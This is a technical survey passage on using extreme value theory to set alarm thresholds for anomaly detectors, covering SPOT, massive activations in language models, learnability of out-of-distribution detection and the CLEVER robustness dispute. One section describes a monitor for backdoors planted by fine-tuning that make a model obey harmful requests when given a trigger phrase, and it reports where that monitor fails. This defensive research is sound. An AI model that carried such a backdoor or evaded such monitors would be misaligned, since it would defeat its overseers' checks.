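Siffer, Fouque and colleagues (2017), in *Anomaly Detection in Streams with Extreme Value Theory*, proposed a method called SPOT (Streaming Peaks-Over-Threshold). The user chooses a target rate q, the probability that an ordinary value sets off the alarm. SPOT takes about 1,000 values for calibration, sets an initial threshold t at their 98th percentile and fits a GPD to the excesses. If N of the n values exceed t, the alarm level is

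z = t + (σ/ξ) · [(qn/N)^(−ξ) − 1]

This is the earlier formula for the tail above a threshold, solved for the level that ordinary values exceed with probability q. Suppose that 2% of values exceed t, q is 0.0001, ξ = 0.1 and σ = 1. Then qn/N = 0.0001/0.02 = 0.005, and the alarm level is

t + 10 × (0.005^(−0.1) − 1) = t + 7.0

With ξ = 0 it would be t + 5.3, and with ξ = −0.1 it would be t + 4.1.

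Only 20 of 1,000 calibration values exceed the 98th percentile, so the first alarm level is very uncertain. If the true ξ is zero, its estimate has a 95% margin of error of about ±0.44. With σ held at 1, the alarm level would range from about t + 2 to t + 21 across that interval.

SPOT therefore keeps refining the fit. A new value above the alarm level sets off the alarm but doesn't affect the fit. A value between t and the alarm level joins the excesses, and SPOT refits the GPD and recalculates the alarm level. A value below t only adds one to n. After 15,000 values there are about 300 excesses, and the margin of error for ξ falls to about ±0.11. Leaving out the values that set off the alarm protects the fit from real anomalies but also removes the largest ordinary values, making the fitted tail somewhat too light.

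SPOT assumes independent values from one unchanging distribution. For drifting data, Siffer and colleagues offer DSPOT, which subtracts the average of the last d values that raised no alarm and applies SPOT to the differences. DSPOT can follow a slow drift, so it may also miss a fault that develops slowly. After a sudden, permanent jump beyond the alarm level, every later value raises an alarm and is left out of the average, so DSPOT never adjusts to the new level.

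### The original tests

Siffer and colleagues tested their methods on data streams, not on neural network activations. They first ran SPOT 100 times on 15,000 independent normal values with a target rate of 0.001, for which the correct alarm level is 3.09. The average error fell as the stream went on and approached the same low value for every calibration batch size, from 300 to 5,000.

They measured the error in the alarm level, which understates the error in the false-alarm rate. An alarm level 10% too low would produce 2.7 times the intended number of false alarms, and one 10% too high would produce a third of the intended number. The correct level was also fairly easy to estimate, because about 15 of 15,000 ordinary values lie beyond it, so by the end of the stream one could estimate it by counting.

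The only test with labelled anomalies used recordings of internet traffic. Some attacks send many SYN packets, which request a connection, to find machines with open ports. SPOT monitored the share of SYN packets in successive 50-millisecond windows. The researchers calibrated it on the last 1,000 windows of one day's recording and ran it on the next day's with q = 0.0001. Flagging all the traffic in every window that set off the alarm caught 86% of the malicious flows, with a false-positive rate below 4%.

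The 4% rate is not directly comparable with q, because it applies to flows while q applies to windows, and a window that contains an attack may also contain harmless traffic. The labels came from MAWILab, which combines the results of several other anomaly detectors, so the test measures agreement with those detectors as much as success in finding attacks.

The two tests of DSPOT used unlabeled data. The upper alarm level for a satellite's magnetic field measurements stayed too high in the second half of the recording because DSPOT retained large peaks from the first half. Siffer and colleagues suggest keeping only the most recent peaks. In the test on the share price of the electricity company EDF, DSPOT flagged the fall that followed news of an explosion at one of the company's power plants.

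### Alarms on network scores

Researchers have since set alarms this way on neural network scores, but no operator of a deployed system appears to have published the resulting false-alarm rate, checked against independently confirmed anomalies.

In industrial monitoring, *DBN-BAAE* fits a GPD to scores from an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct its input. *A Data-Driven OBE Magnetic Interference Compensation Method* fits one to the squared errors of a model that predicts magnetic readings. Squaring keeps the errors in the same order but doubles ξ if their tail is heavy, so the choice of score affects the extrapolation. *A Framework for End-to-End Deep Learning-Based Anomaly Detection in Transportation Networks* (2019) uses the 98th percentile and a target rate between 0.001 and 0.00001.

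Some designs make the actual false-alarm rate less likely to match the target. *DeepHYDRA* (2024) applies SPOT to a transformer's scores and calibrates it on the first 10% of the training data, which may set the alarm level too low for new data. *Causally-Constrained Probabilistic Forecasting for Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) multiplies SPOT's alarm level by a constant. For example, if t = 10, σ = 1 and ξ = 0, a target of 0.0001 gives an alarm level of 15.3. Multiplying that level by 0.8 lowers it to 12.2 and raises the false-alarm rate to 0.002, about 20 times the target.

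*FourStat* (2026) compares several ways of setting the alarm threshold, including a GEV fitted to block maxima. A false-alarm rate calculated from that GEV applies to blocks rather than to single scores. With blocks of 100 independent scores, if 1% of block maxima exceed a threshold, only about 0.01% of single scores do.

What counts as a true anomaly varies just as much. *Online Electric Vehicle Charging Detection Based on Memory-based Transformer* (2024) applies SPOT to household electricity data to detect when a car is charging. *Causally-Constrained Probabilistic Forecasting* adjusts its detections by segment. In the usual form of this adjustment, a single alarm in an anomalous segment counts as detecting every point in that segment. A detector that raised alarms at random on 1% of points would then be credited with detecting 63% of 100-point segments.

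Studies that do not use extreme value theory give some idea of what operators need. *Online Monitoring Framework for Automotive Time Series Data using JEPA Embeddings* (2026), a study of automated vehicle fleets, reports detecting 23.4% of anomalies at a false-positive rate of 1% and 52.9% at 5%. *Detecting bus delays and service anomalies in Niterói* (2026) flags the most unusual 5% of 22,605 bus trips, or about 57 a day, because an operator can review that many. It had no confirmed anomalies to compare with the flagged trips.

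The bus study also found that the alarm rule limited detection more than the score did. With a single rule for all lines, the detector flagged 5.7% of trips on the most disrupted day, hardly more than usual. Rescaling the scores within each bus line raised that day's share to 29.3%, compared with 6.1% over the whole period. A GPD fitted to the pooled scores would have had the same weakness as one fitted to mixed classes.

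*Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026), a study of attacks on industrial sensors, comes closest to needing a fitted tail. It sets its alarm threshold by counting calibration scores, and six days of data were too few to guarantee a false-positive rate below 0.001. A GPD could extrapolate further. But the study also found that calibration data and new data became less interchangeable at extreme levels, which would also weaken a GPD fitted to the same six days.

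For driving, *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) fits a gamma distribution to all of an autoencoder's reconstruction errors and sets the alarm threshold for a false-alarm rate of 1%. Using this fit to set thresholds for much lower rates is riskier, because a gamma distribution always has ξ = 0 and the fit depends mostly on the many ordinary errors in the middle of the distribution.

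Medical examples are scarcer. The survey *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) lists a 2020 skin disease classifier that uses extreme value theory to reject unknown conditions. *Extreme Binary Classification* (2026) mentions that the theory has recently been used to set decision thresholds for medical tests, and itself applies the theory to the opposite error, missing a positive case.

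### Massive activations in language models

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It represents each token by a list of several thousand numbers, called the hidden state, and each layer adds its output to those numbers. The values of one dimension of the hidden state across all the tokens in a prompt correspond to a feature map in an image network. The largest value over all tokens and dimensions is not necessarily a sign of how unusual the prompt is.

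Extreme activations may not indicate an anomalous input, because a language model can produce them in the same places whatever the input. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that in a middle layer of LLaMA2-7B, the median activation had a magnitude of about 0.2 and the largest about 2,600. At most four of some 40,000 activations were this extreme. They always occurred in dimensions 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. They appeared abruptly in the second layer and lasted until the 30th.

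These massive activations also hardly changed from one text to another. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over 100 texts.

| Model | Largest activation | Second largest | Median activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 2,556.8 ± 141.0 | −1,507.0 ± 83.0 | 0.2 ± 0.3 |
| LLaMA2-13B | −1,277.5 ± 14.6 | −787.8 ± 8.0 | −0.3 ± 0.6 |

The standard deviation of the largest activation by magnitude is about 6% of its mean in LLaMA2-7B and 1% in LLaMA2-13B. In LLaMA2-7B, a strange prompt could raise some other activation from 1 to 1,000 without changing the maximum. The massive activations dominate both the maximum and the minimum in LLaMA2-7B, but in LLaMA2-13B both massive activations are negative, so they dominate only the minimum.

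The model's accuracy depends on these activations but very little on their variation. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that setting them to zero in LLaMA2-7B reduced average accuracy on five sets of questions from 68.95% to 36.75%, while setting them to their average values gave 68.94%. The activations therefore work like constants built into the network. A GPD fitted to the raw maxima could fit well but describe only small fluctuations in such a constant.

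*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) explains why the content of the prompt matters so little. The first token can attend only to itself, so the early attention layers apply the same linear map to it in every prompt. This pushes its hidden state towards a direction that a later block greatly amplifies. In the seven models tested, more than 98% of vocabulary items produced massive activations when placed first, but rarely did so elsewhere. Most of the exceptions in first position were rare characters that probably appeared seldom in the training data. An unusually small maximum may therefore indicate that the first token is unfamiliar, but it does not show whether the request as a whole is.

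The largest activation depends heavily on how a model is built and trained. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained several versions of a seven-billion-parameter model. The largest activation was 3,818 in the standard version, 12,275 without weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and 92 with a different arrangement of normalisation. The versions predicted text about equally well. In *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026), a small model's largest value was 17,536, compared with 378 in a version with gates on its attention layers. An alarm level calibrated on one model therefore can't be reused for another, even if both were trained on the same text.

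Many vision transformers also have massive activations. These too tend to stay in fixed dimensions, but they appear at varying patches of the image.

### Normalising or excluding dimensions

Transformers already normalise hidden states before most calculations. A common method, RMSNorm, divides the hidden state by its length and multiplies it by √d, where d is the number of dimensions. No value can then exceed √d (64 if d is 4,096), but the massive activations remain the largest.

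Suppose the first token has activations of 2,557 and −1,507, and the rest of its activations have magnitude 1. RMSNorm reduces the largest to 55 and those of magnitude 1 to 0.02. Another token has 4,095 activations of magnitude 1 and an unusual one of 50, which RMSNorm reduces to 39. The maximum over the prompt is 55, so even after normalisation it does not reflect the unusual activation. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that this normalisation makes the hidden states of different tokens with massive activations nearly identical.

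Standardising each dimension works better only if the analyst does it prompt by prompt. Suppose that in one dimension the activation is always 2,557 for the first of 100 tokens and zero for the others. Over all tokens, the mean is 25.6 and the standard deviation is 254, so the first token is 10 standard deviations above the mean in every prompt, including ordinary ones.

The analyst should record each dimension's maximum for each ordinary prompt and compare a new maximum with that dimension's list. A maximum of 2,700 in LLaMA2-7B's largest dimension would be only one standard deviation above average, while a maximum of 14 would be ten standard deviations above average in a dimension whose maxima average 4 with a standard deviation of 1. Comparing a channel with its own usual range also made the largest difference in the experiments on Gram matrices.

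Excluding the affected dimensions is simpler and discards only two of 4,096 in LLaMA2-7B. But Sun, Chen and colleagues also found ten other dimensions in that model, and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, where activations are moderately large for many tokens in nearly every text. These could dominate the raw maximum after the exclusion. Excluding tokens is harder because in some models massive activations also occur at commas and at words such as "and" and "of", so a detector that included those tokens would partly measure punctuation.

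### Detecting anomalous prompts

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have fitted a GEV or GPD to a language model's activations to detect anomalous prompts. The nearest equivalent is WeightWatch, a range monitor introduced in *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025). It is designed to find behaviour that someone has hidden in a model by further training, such as a backdoor that makes the model comply with harmful requests when a prompt contains a secret phrase.

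WeightWatch subtracts the original model's weights from the retrained model's and finds the 40 directions per layer in which they differ most. For every token, it calculates the cosine similarity between the activations and each direction. It records the smallest and largest similarity seen so far and flags a prompt if any token's similarity falls outside that range. Cosine similarity ignores the length of the activation vector, and the directions come from the change in weights, so a constant that both models share need not dominate.

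As with the box monitors described earlier, each extra direction adds false alarms. With m directions and n independent prompts from one source, the false-alarm rate is at most about 2m/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so the bound falls to 1% only after 256,000 prompts.

Across nine combinations of training method and trigger, WeightWatch had a false-alarm rate of 0.2% to 0.7% on ordinary conversations. It flagged at least 93% of responses to prompts with the trigger in eight combinations and 67% in the ninth. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the 67% to trigger words, such as "OpenAI", that were common in the calibration conversations and so widened the normal range. A repeat with different words gave a much better result.

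At a false-alarm rate of 2%, a detector that uses only the size of the difference between the two models' activations caught more than 96% of triggered prompts in two models, but 52%, 20% and 12% in three others. WeightWatch, which uses the direction of unusual activations, was far more reliable, catching at least 98.7% in all five.

These figures measure detection only the first time a trigger appears. WeightWatch widens its range after every alarm, so it may miss a second prompt with the same trigger. SPOT avoids this by leaving flagged values out of its fit. These tests also used planted anomalies, which are known to be anomalous but perhaps easier to separate from normal inputs than natural ones.

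Other monitors score every token with a probe, a small classifier trained on activations to recognise a known kind of content, and then take the maximum. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) uses the highest score so that a short harmful passage does not get lost in a long text. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) points out that scores can also peak on technical keywords in harmless text and cause false alarms. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) includes a compromise, the largest average score over any run of T consecutive tokens.

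Extreme value theory helps explain how such maxima depend on length. If each ordinary token independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding the alarm level, a text of 100 tokens sets off a false alarm 1% of the time and a text of 10,000 tokens 63% of the time. For a tail with ξ = 0, keeping the rate at 1% for the longer text requires raising the alarm level by σ · log 100 = 4.6σ. Neighbouring tokens are not independent, so a real monitor would also need an estimate of the extremal index.

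### Tails of model outputs

Researchers have applied extreme value theory more directly to language model outputs. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates the probability that each query in a test set produces a given harmful output. It then extrapolates the tail of these probabilities to forecast the highest probability among the many more queries that users will send. Its forecasts, based on a Gumbel tail, were more accurate than those of a log-normal model, which underestimated the extremes. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) makes similar forecasts. Both papers estimate risk across a population of queries, so neither provides a test for whether a single prompt is anomalous.

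Sampling can sometimes replace extrapolation. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) searches for prompts that make a model consume excessive resources. It samples in stages, each focused on worse prompts than the last, and multiplies the conditional probabilities, so three stages at one in ten each give one in 1,000. The estimates for 12 models varied greatly with the distribution of prompts. Estimates for any alarm on activations must also depend on that distribution, since "one in 10,000" is meaningful only for a stated source of ordinary prompts.

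*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) found serious errors in GPD fits to toxicity scores, which run from 0 to 1. With 30,000 prompts per model, a goodness-of-fit test rejected the GPD for three of four models. For one model, the top 1% of scores clustered near the upper limit and gave ξ = −1.01, a value at which maximum likelihood is unreliable. In a smaller pilot, an apparent difference in tail shape was noise, which a goodness-of-fit test would not have revealed. Fitting the logits instead of the probabilities gave a shape near zero. A probe that outputs a probability has the same upper limit, so an analyst should fit the tail of its logit instead.

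## Tests and arguments that show where the signals fail

An operator who fits a tail distribution to ordinary inputs can control how often those inputs set off an alarm. The fit uses no anomalies, so the operator can't use it to estimate what share of anomalies the alarm will catch.

### One alarm level, different anomalies

Suppose ordinary scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the alarm level is 3.09, which one ordinary input in 1,000 exceeds. If anomalies have scores that average 5, with the same standard deviation, the detector catches 97% of them. If their scores average 1, it catches 2%. Anomalies can set off alarms less often than ordinary inputs, for example if their scores average 0 and vary less. A better estimate of the tail would not change these rates, because the alarm level is already exactly right for ordinary inputs.

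Berglind and colleagues tested a detector that used the maximum and minimum activations of whole layers in a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100. They set the threshold to flag 5% of ordinary CIFAR-100 images. The Mahalanobis version of the detector caught 97.9% of resized scene photographs but only 1.7% of CIFAR-10 images, so it flagged CIFAR-10 images less often than ordinary ones.

### When detection can be learned

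*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) examines when a method trained only on ordinary data can have a performance guarantee. Each situation it considers has a distribution of ordinary inputs, a distribution of anomalies and a share of anomalies in the mix. Detection is "learnable" for a set of situations if some algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest achievable error as training data accumulate, at a rate that holds for every situation in the set.

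"Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?" proved that detection is not learnable if the detector must handle every possible distribution of ordinary and anomalous inputs. The main obstacle is overlap between the two kinds of input. Suppose ordinary scores are spread evenly from 0 to 10 and anomalous ones from 5 to 15. A score of 7 could then come from either kind. The detector makes fewer errors by accepting such scores if anomalies make up 10% of inputs, but by rejecting them if anomalies make up 90%. The training data contain no anomalies, so no algorithm can work out from them which rule to use.

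Fang and colleagues proved a similar result for AUROC, even though AUROC does not depend on the share of anomalies. The best ranking depends on where the anomalies lie. In the table, every ranking lists scores outside 0 to 10 as the most anomalous.

| AUROC (%) | Anomalies from 5 to 15 | Anomalies from −5 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Scores from 0 to 5 ranked most ordinary | 87.5 | 62.5 |
| Scores from 5 to 10 ranked most ordinary | 62.5 | 87.5 |
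| Scores from 0 to 10 ranked equally | 75 | 75 |

A two-sided test is most like the last row. It detects each kind of anomaly somewhat less well than a one-sided test for that kind, but it avoids doing badly on either.

Anomaly detection can be unlearnable even when anomalies never overlap with ordinary inputs. For detectors built from fully connected networks, Fang and colleagues proved that detecting non-overlapping anomalies is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet that condition, but there are about 10^7,398 possible images of the size used in CIFAR-10, so the result is little help in practice. The more useful positive results apply only to restricted sets of situations. For instance, if there are only finitely many possible distributions of ordinary inputs, detection is learnable exactly when one rule can be nearly optimal for the ordinary inputs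 and for every anomaly distribution that might accompany them. Fang and colleagues conclude that we should not expect any detector to work in every situation.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-distribution (OOD) Detection*, relaxed the definition of learnability by letting the amount of data needed depend on the distribution. Even so, detecting anomalies that don't overlap with ordinary inputs is not learnable in general, which disproved a conjecture by Fang's group. It becomes learnable if every anomaly is more than a known distance τ from the region of ordinary inputs. A detector that accepts an input only if it lies within τ of a training example then catches every anomaly and, with enough examples, accepts nearly all ordinary inputs.

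This is nearest-neighbour detection with a threshold that comes from knowledge about anomalies. In practice, nobody knows τ, and a GPD fitted to ordinary distances can't supply it because the fit doesn't describe how close anomalies come to ordinary inputs. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may do well in practice because real data and benchmarks have convenient properties such as this separation. That seems plausible, but if so, a good benchmark result applies only to anomalies that share those properties.

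### Unknown classes that resemble known ones

Unknown classes are hardest to separate reliably from known ones when the two look alike. In *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, Dietterich and Guyer (2022) tested a network trained on 1,000 ImageNet classes against two sets of 1,000 unknown classes, one easy and one hard. The maximum logit had an AUROC of 81.8 on the easy set and 73.2 on the hard one. The AUROC for Mahalanobis distance fell from 63.5 to 51.5, close to chance. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) uses the term "familiarity trap" for networks' tendency to confidently mistake such classes for known ones.

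Layer extremes, already weak on near anomalies, were barely better than chance on ImageNet-O, one of the near test sets for ImageNet. Rajasekaran and colleagues report an AUROC of 50.6, compared with 75.4 for nearest-neighbour distance on the same network. The network's features therefore contained useful information that the layer extremes had lost.

Sometimes the features lack the information needed to tell an anomalous input from a normal one. A network trained to classify cats and dogs need not learn what distinguishes a fox from a dog. If a fox and a dog produce identical activations, they also get identical scores, whatever distribution the analyst fits to those activations. Exact matches are unlikely, but near matches are enough to make a detector fail. *Cascading Unknown Detection with Known Classification for Open Set Recognition* (2024) describes this as a general difficulty, in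 which networks confidently place unknown classes in regions that belong to known ones.

### Familiar parts in a new arrangement

A global maximum discards position, so it can miss an anomaly made of ordinary parts in the wrong places. Suppose one channel responds to eyes and another to mouths, and a normal face gives maxima of 8 and 7. Moving the mouth to the forehead changes where the mouth channel responds but not how strongly, so the maxima are still 8 and 7. Extra copies don't change the maximum either, so a face with three eyes has the same maximum in the eye channel as a face with two.

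Averaging the activation maps could reveal a third eye on a face, but not a misplaced mouth. The Gram detector multiplies the activations of two channels at the same position, so it would detect a mouth on top of an eye but not one moved to an empty patch of skin.

Channels in deeper layers could help because each of their activations depends on a larger part of the image. A channel that responds to a whole face might respond weakly to a face whose parts have been rearranged. But training favors such a channel only if the arrangement of parts helps to separate the known classes. Detecting an eye may be enough to tell faces from cars.

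Berglind and colleagues note that their extremes make no use of the image's layout, yet they got strong results on many test sets. Those sets contain other photographs, digits, textures and noise, which differ from the training images in much more than the arrangement of parts. A fair test would rearrange the parts of known objects while leaving colour, texture and contrast unchanged. Such a test would matter more than another set of unfamiliar photographs in factory inspection, where a defect may be a normal screw in the wrong hole.

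### The familiarity hypothesis

Dietterich and Guyer propose that logit-based detectors succeed mainly by responding to the absence of familiar features, not the presence of new ones. A logit is a weighted sum of features. An unknown object activates fewer of the features that raise the logits of known classes, so its largest logit tends to be lower.

In a network trained on six of the CIFAR-10 classes, images from those classes had an average of about ten features with an activation above 1, compared with about six for images from the other four classes.

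In a second experiment, Dietterich and Guyer tested whether the missing features describe the object or its background. They trained a classifier on eight kinds of object, including dogs and trains, then blurred the object in each test image while leaving the background sharp. If blurring weakened a feature, they counted it as responding to the presence of the object. Then, for 857 images of unknown classes, they compared each feature's contribution to the largest logit with its usual contribution for known objects.

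Object features with positive weights accounted for nearly all the variation in the scores. In the image the detector scored as most novel, the logit dropped by 7.5, and these features accounted for 6.2 of that. In the images it scored as least novel, the same features contributed more than they usually do for known objects. The detector missed these anomalies because the images contained familiar features.

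The hypothesis also led to predictions:

- **Hidden objects should cause false alarms.** With blurring as a stand-in for an obstruction, the AUROC fell from 67.1 to 54.0 when only the known objects were blurred.
- **Training on extra classes should help**, because the network learns more specific features. Adding 80 classes to ten known ones raised the AUROC from 75.7 to 88.6.
- **Maximum logit should beat Mahalanobis distance**, which doesn't weight features by their relevance to each class. It did, by 88.3 to 59.7 on CIFAR-10.

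The last result is the weakest support for the hypothesis. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues described earlier, the gap on near anomalies for CIFAR-10 was only about three points. Nearest-neighbour distance beat both scores there, although it uses every feature and ignores the length of the feature vector. Better features would also explain the benefit of extra classes under almost any theory of detection. The blurring experiments are more specific and make a good case that the hypothesis explains the maximum logit.

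Dietterich and Guyer point out that if a photograph contains both a familiar object and an unknown one, the familiar object activates its usual features and the detector misses the unknown one. Taking a global maximum has the same weakness, since the stronger response hides the other. They suggest locating the objects first and scoring each separately, which works only if the locating system can find kinds of object that were absent from its training data. An attacker can also optimise an anomalous input so that the detector scores it as normal.

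### Which tail should show the anomaly

If unknown objects lack familiar features, the maxima of the last feature maps should be unusually low. A test of the upper tail would then miss most of these anomalies, which a test of the lower tail would catch.

Mixing classes also causes errors in the lower tail, because a low maximum is suspicious only if the input should have a high one. Suppose that the maximum of a fur-detecting channel is normally distributed with mean 8 and standard deviation 1 for dogs, which make up 10% of inputs, and with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5 for everything else. An anomaly that the network labels "dog" has a maximum of 5. About 10% of all ordinary inputs have a higher maximum, so the two-sided p-value is 0.2. Among dogs alone, 5 is three standard deviations below the mean and the p-value is 0.003. A detector that pools the classes would therefore miss the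 anomaly, so a lower-tail test should compare each input with ordinary inputs from its predicted class, as MaSF does.

Hassan and colleagues found that most channels have lower maxima on anomalies, which fits the hypothesis. The unusually strong activations in other experiments do not contradict the hypothesis, because it concerns unknown objects and the features nearest the output. Noise or an odd texture may produce strong responses in early layers and still lack the features of any known object.

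Testing both tails can catch anomalies that a one-tailed test would miss, with little loss of sensitivity. It halves the false alarms allowed in each tail, but for a tail with ξ = 0 that moves the cutoff outwards by only σ · log 2, or 0.69σ.

### False alarms from harmless changes

A change in lighting can move activations into the tail without changing what the image shows. In a ReLU network with no bias terms, multiplying every pixel value by 1.2 multiplies every activation by 1.2. Real networks have bias terms, so the scaling is only approximate, but many channels can still shift together.

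The table shows how this affects a detector that flags large maxima. Each channel has the same upper tail as in an earlier example, with 5% of ordinary maxima above 8, σ = 1 and ξ = 0. The last column assumes 512 independent channels and a cutoff of 0.0001 in each.

| Increase in every maximum | False alarms in one channel with a cutoff of 0.001 | Ordinary inputs flagged by at least one of 512 channels |
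|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 5% |
| 10% | 0.3% | 17% |
| 20% | 0.7% | 42% |

Correlation between channels would lower the figures for brighter images in the last column, but the detector would still raise far more false alarms than its operator intended.

One remedy is to give every image the same average brightness and contrast before it enters the network, but this also hides anomalies that differ from ordinary images mainly in contrast. Another is to include altered images in the reference data, which widens the ordinary range and so makes real anomalies harder to detect.

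The logistic version of Berglind and colleagues' detector learns to reject altered images only if the network misclassifies them. The alterations include multiplying brightness by 0.2 to 2 and, in blurred or noisy images, multiplying contrast by 1/8 to 8. The regression can therefore learn to tolerate such changes when they don't cause misclassification. This suits an operator who cares about wrong classifications, but not one who needs to know that a camera is failing. The Mahalanobis version computes its averages only from unaltered training images, so it has no such tolerance.

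A new sensor can have the same effect as new lighting. Garov and Chaudhuri mention medical classifiers being used on different patients or under different hospital protocols. A hospital that replaces its scanner may need to recalibrate the detector even if the classifier is still accurate.

### Calibration that drifts

Conditions can also change gradually, as a lens gets dirty or the seasons turn. The effect on false alarms depends on the tail of the score distribution. If ordinary scores have an exponential tail with scale σ and all rise by half of σ, the false-alarm rate goes up by a factor of 1.65 at every alarm level. If they are normal and rise by half a standard deviation, an alarm level meant for one ordinary input in 1,000 produces 4.8 times as many false alarms as intended, and one meant for one in 100,000 produces about 8.3 times as many. Light-tailed scores are therefore most sensitive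 to drift at strict alarm levels, where an analyst is most likely to need a fitted tail.

Counting false alarms is a slow way to notice this because so few occur. Counting scores above the moderate threshold u is faster. If 5% of ordinary scores should exceed u, the operator expects about 50 among the latest 1,000, give or take 14. After the exponential drift just described, about 82 would exceed u.

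However, somebody has to look at the inputs to find out why a count is unusually high. The extra 32 scores could come from a dirty lens or from a run of real anomalies. Refitting the tail automatically is risky because, if the extra scores were anomalies, the detector would learn to accept them, much as DSPOT can adapt to a slowly developing fault.

### When sampling misses the true extreme

Even without anomalies or changed conditions, extreme value theory can misestimate an extreme when the sample contains no sign of its true value. The clearest dispute about this arose over CLEVER, a measure of how robust a classifier is to small changes in its input, which Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*.

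CLEVER estimates how much an image x₀ must change before the network predicts another class. Let g(x) be the logit of the current class minus the logit of the other one. If g changes by at most L per unit of distance, the prediction can't switch to that class within a distance of g(x₀)/L. For example, with a logit gap of 6 and L = 12, no change smaller than 0.5 can switch the prediction to that class.

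L, the steepest slope of g anywhere in a ball around the image, is hard to find. Weng and colleagues sample 1,024 random points in the ball, calculate the slope at each and keep the largest. They repeat this 500 times and fit a reversed Weibull distribution to the 500 maxima. The upper limit of the fitted distribution is their estimate of L. If the estimate is too low, the network looks safer than it is. For example, if L is 12 but the estimate is 3, the calculated safe distance is 2 instead of 0.5.

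For nearly all the images, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test did not reject the fitted reversed Weibull distribution, but the test covers only the sampled slopes.

A more telling check compares the scores with the sizes of changes already known to alter the prediction. If a score is larger than such a change, it isn't a lower bound on the distance needed to alter the prediction. With Euclidean distance and the stronger of two attacks, this happened for 15% to 25% of images on the ImageNet network Inception-v3, depending on the choice of target class, and for 1% to 4% on ResNet-50. Weng and colleagues note that the excess was fairly small in these cases.

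Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that CLEVER only estimates a bound, and the estimate may not be a valid bound. His counterexample rounds each input value to one of a fixed set of levels before it reaches the network. The output then changes in jumps and is flat between them. Random points almost never land on a jump, so every sampled slope is zero and the network appears perfectly robust.

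CLEVER assumes a function without jumps, so Goodfellow replaced each jump with a steep but continuous ramp. Narrower ramps are steeper, and samples are less likely to hit them. If the ramps took up a billionth of the range of a single input, there would be a 99.95% chance that all 512,000 of CLEVER's samples missed them. Choosing a different tail distribution can't help, because the samples would contain no information about the ramps. Goodfellow added that rounding inside a computer can unintentionally have similar effects, and that CLEVER gives no warning when this happens.

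Weng's group replied later that year in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018). They argue that CLEVER is for designers who know how their network processes its input and can therefore calculate the slopes as if the rounding step were absent, since rounding hardly changes the image. They tried this on a 121-layer DenseNet with 100 ImageNet images. With a randomly chosen class as the alternative, the average score was 0.356 for the plain network, 0.262 with coarser colour levels and 0.278 with JPEG compression. Hidden slopes would have raised the scores, but both steps lowered them. The group concluded that this approach remedied Goodfellow's concerns.

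It corrects for the staircase, but only if the user knows the staircase is there. Goodfellow had already acknowledged that a user who knows about such a problem and can remove it may get reasonable estimates. His broader point still holds, because a network could have a small, steep region that its designer doesn't know about.

*A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) compares CLEVER's estimates of L with those of a validated method. CLEVER's estimates were typically only about 1% too low, which is impressive for a sampling method. But at one point in the training of a network with 3,000 neurons, CLEVER gave about 127, compared with less than 4 at every other point, and the validated method confirmed that 127 was wrong. That error makes the network look far less robust than it is, so a fitted upper limit can be too high as well as too low.

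*Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) shows how to calculate L exactly for some measures of distance, but also proves that even approximating it is hard in general. According to *Stochastic Sample Approximations of (Local) Moduli of Continuity* (2025), sampling points unevenly works better when slopes vanish in some areas and vary widely in others, as is common in deep and wide networks. But *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) notes that a sample gives only a lower bound on L unless it covers every possible input.

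A detector's calibration set can miss a rare kind of ordinary input. Suppose one ordinary photograph in 50,000 shows thick fog and always scores far above the alarm level. A calibration set of 10,000 photographs has an 82% chance of containing none of these. The GPD may then fit the other photographs perfectly and pass every check on held-out data. If the operator sets the alarm for one false alarm in 100,000, foggy photographs add two more per 100,000, which makes the true rate three times the target.
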